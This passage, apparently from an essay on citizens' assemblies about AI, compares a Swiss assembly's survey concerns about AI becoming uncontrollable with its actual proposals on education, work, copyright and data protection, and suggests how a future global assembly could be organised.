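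The Swiss assembly partly supports this. In the survey before the assembly, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable, and slightly fewer were that concerned about job losses. Jobs became one of the assembly's five issues, but loss of control did not. In their preamble, the members call for limits on AI's autonomous decisions, but their proposals deal mainly with education, work, copyright, data protection and cybercrime.

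The members may have thought these problems more urgent, or easier for Switzerland to address. They may also have spent little time on loss of control because the speakers spent little time on it. Organisers of a global assembly could guard against this by asking people who disagree about catastrophic risk to write that part of the briefing together. They could also set the date of a second assembly before the first one meets, so that governments could not treat an early answer as final.
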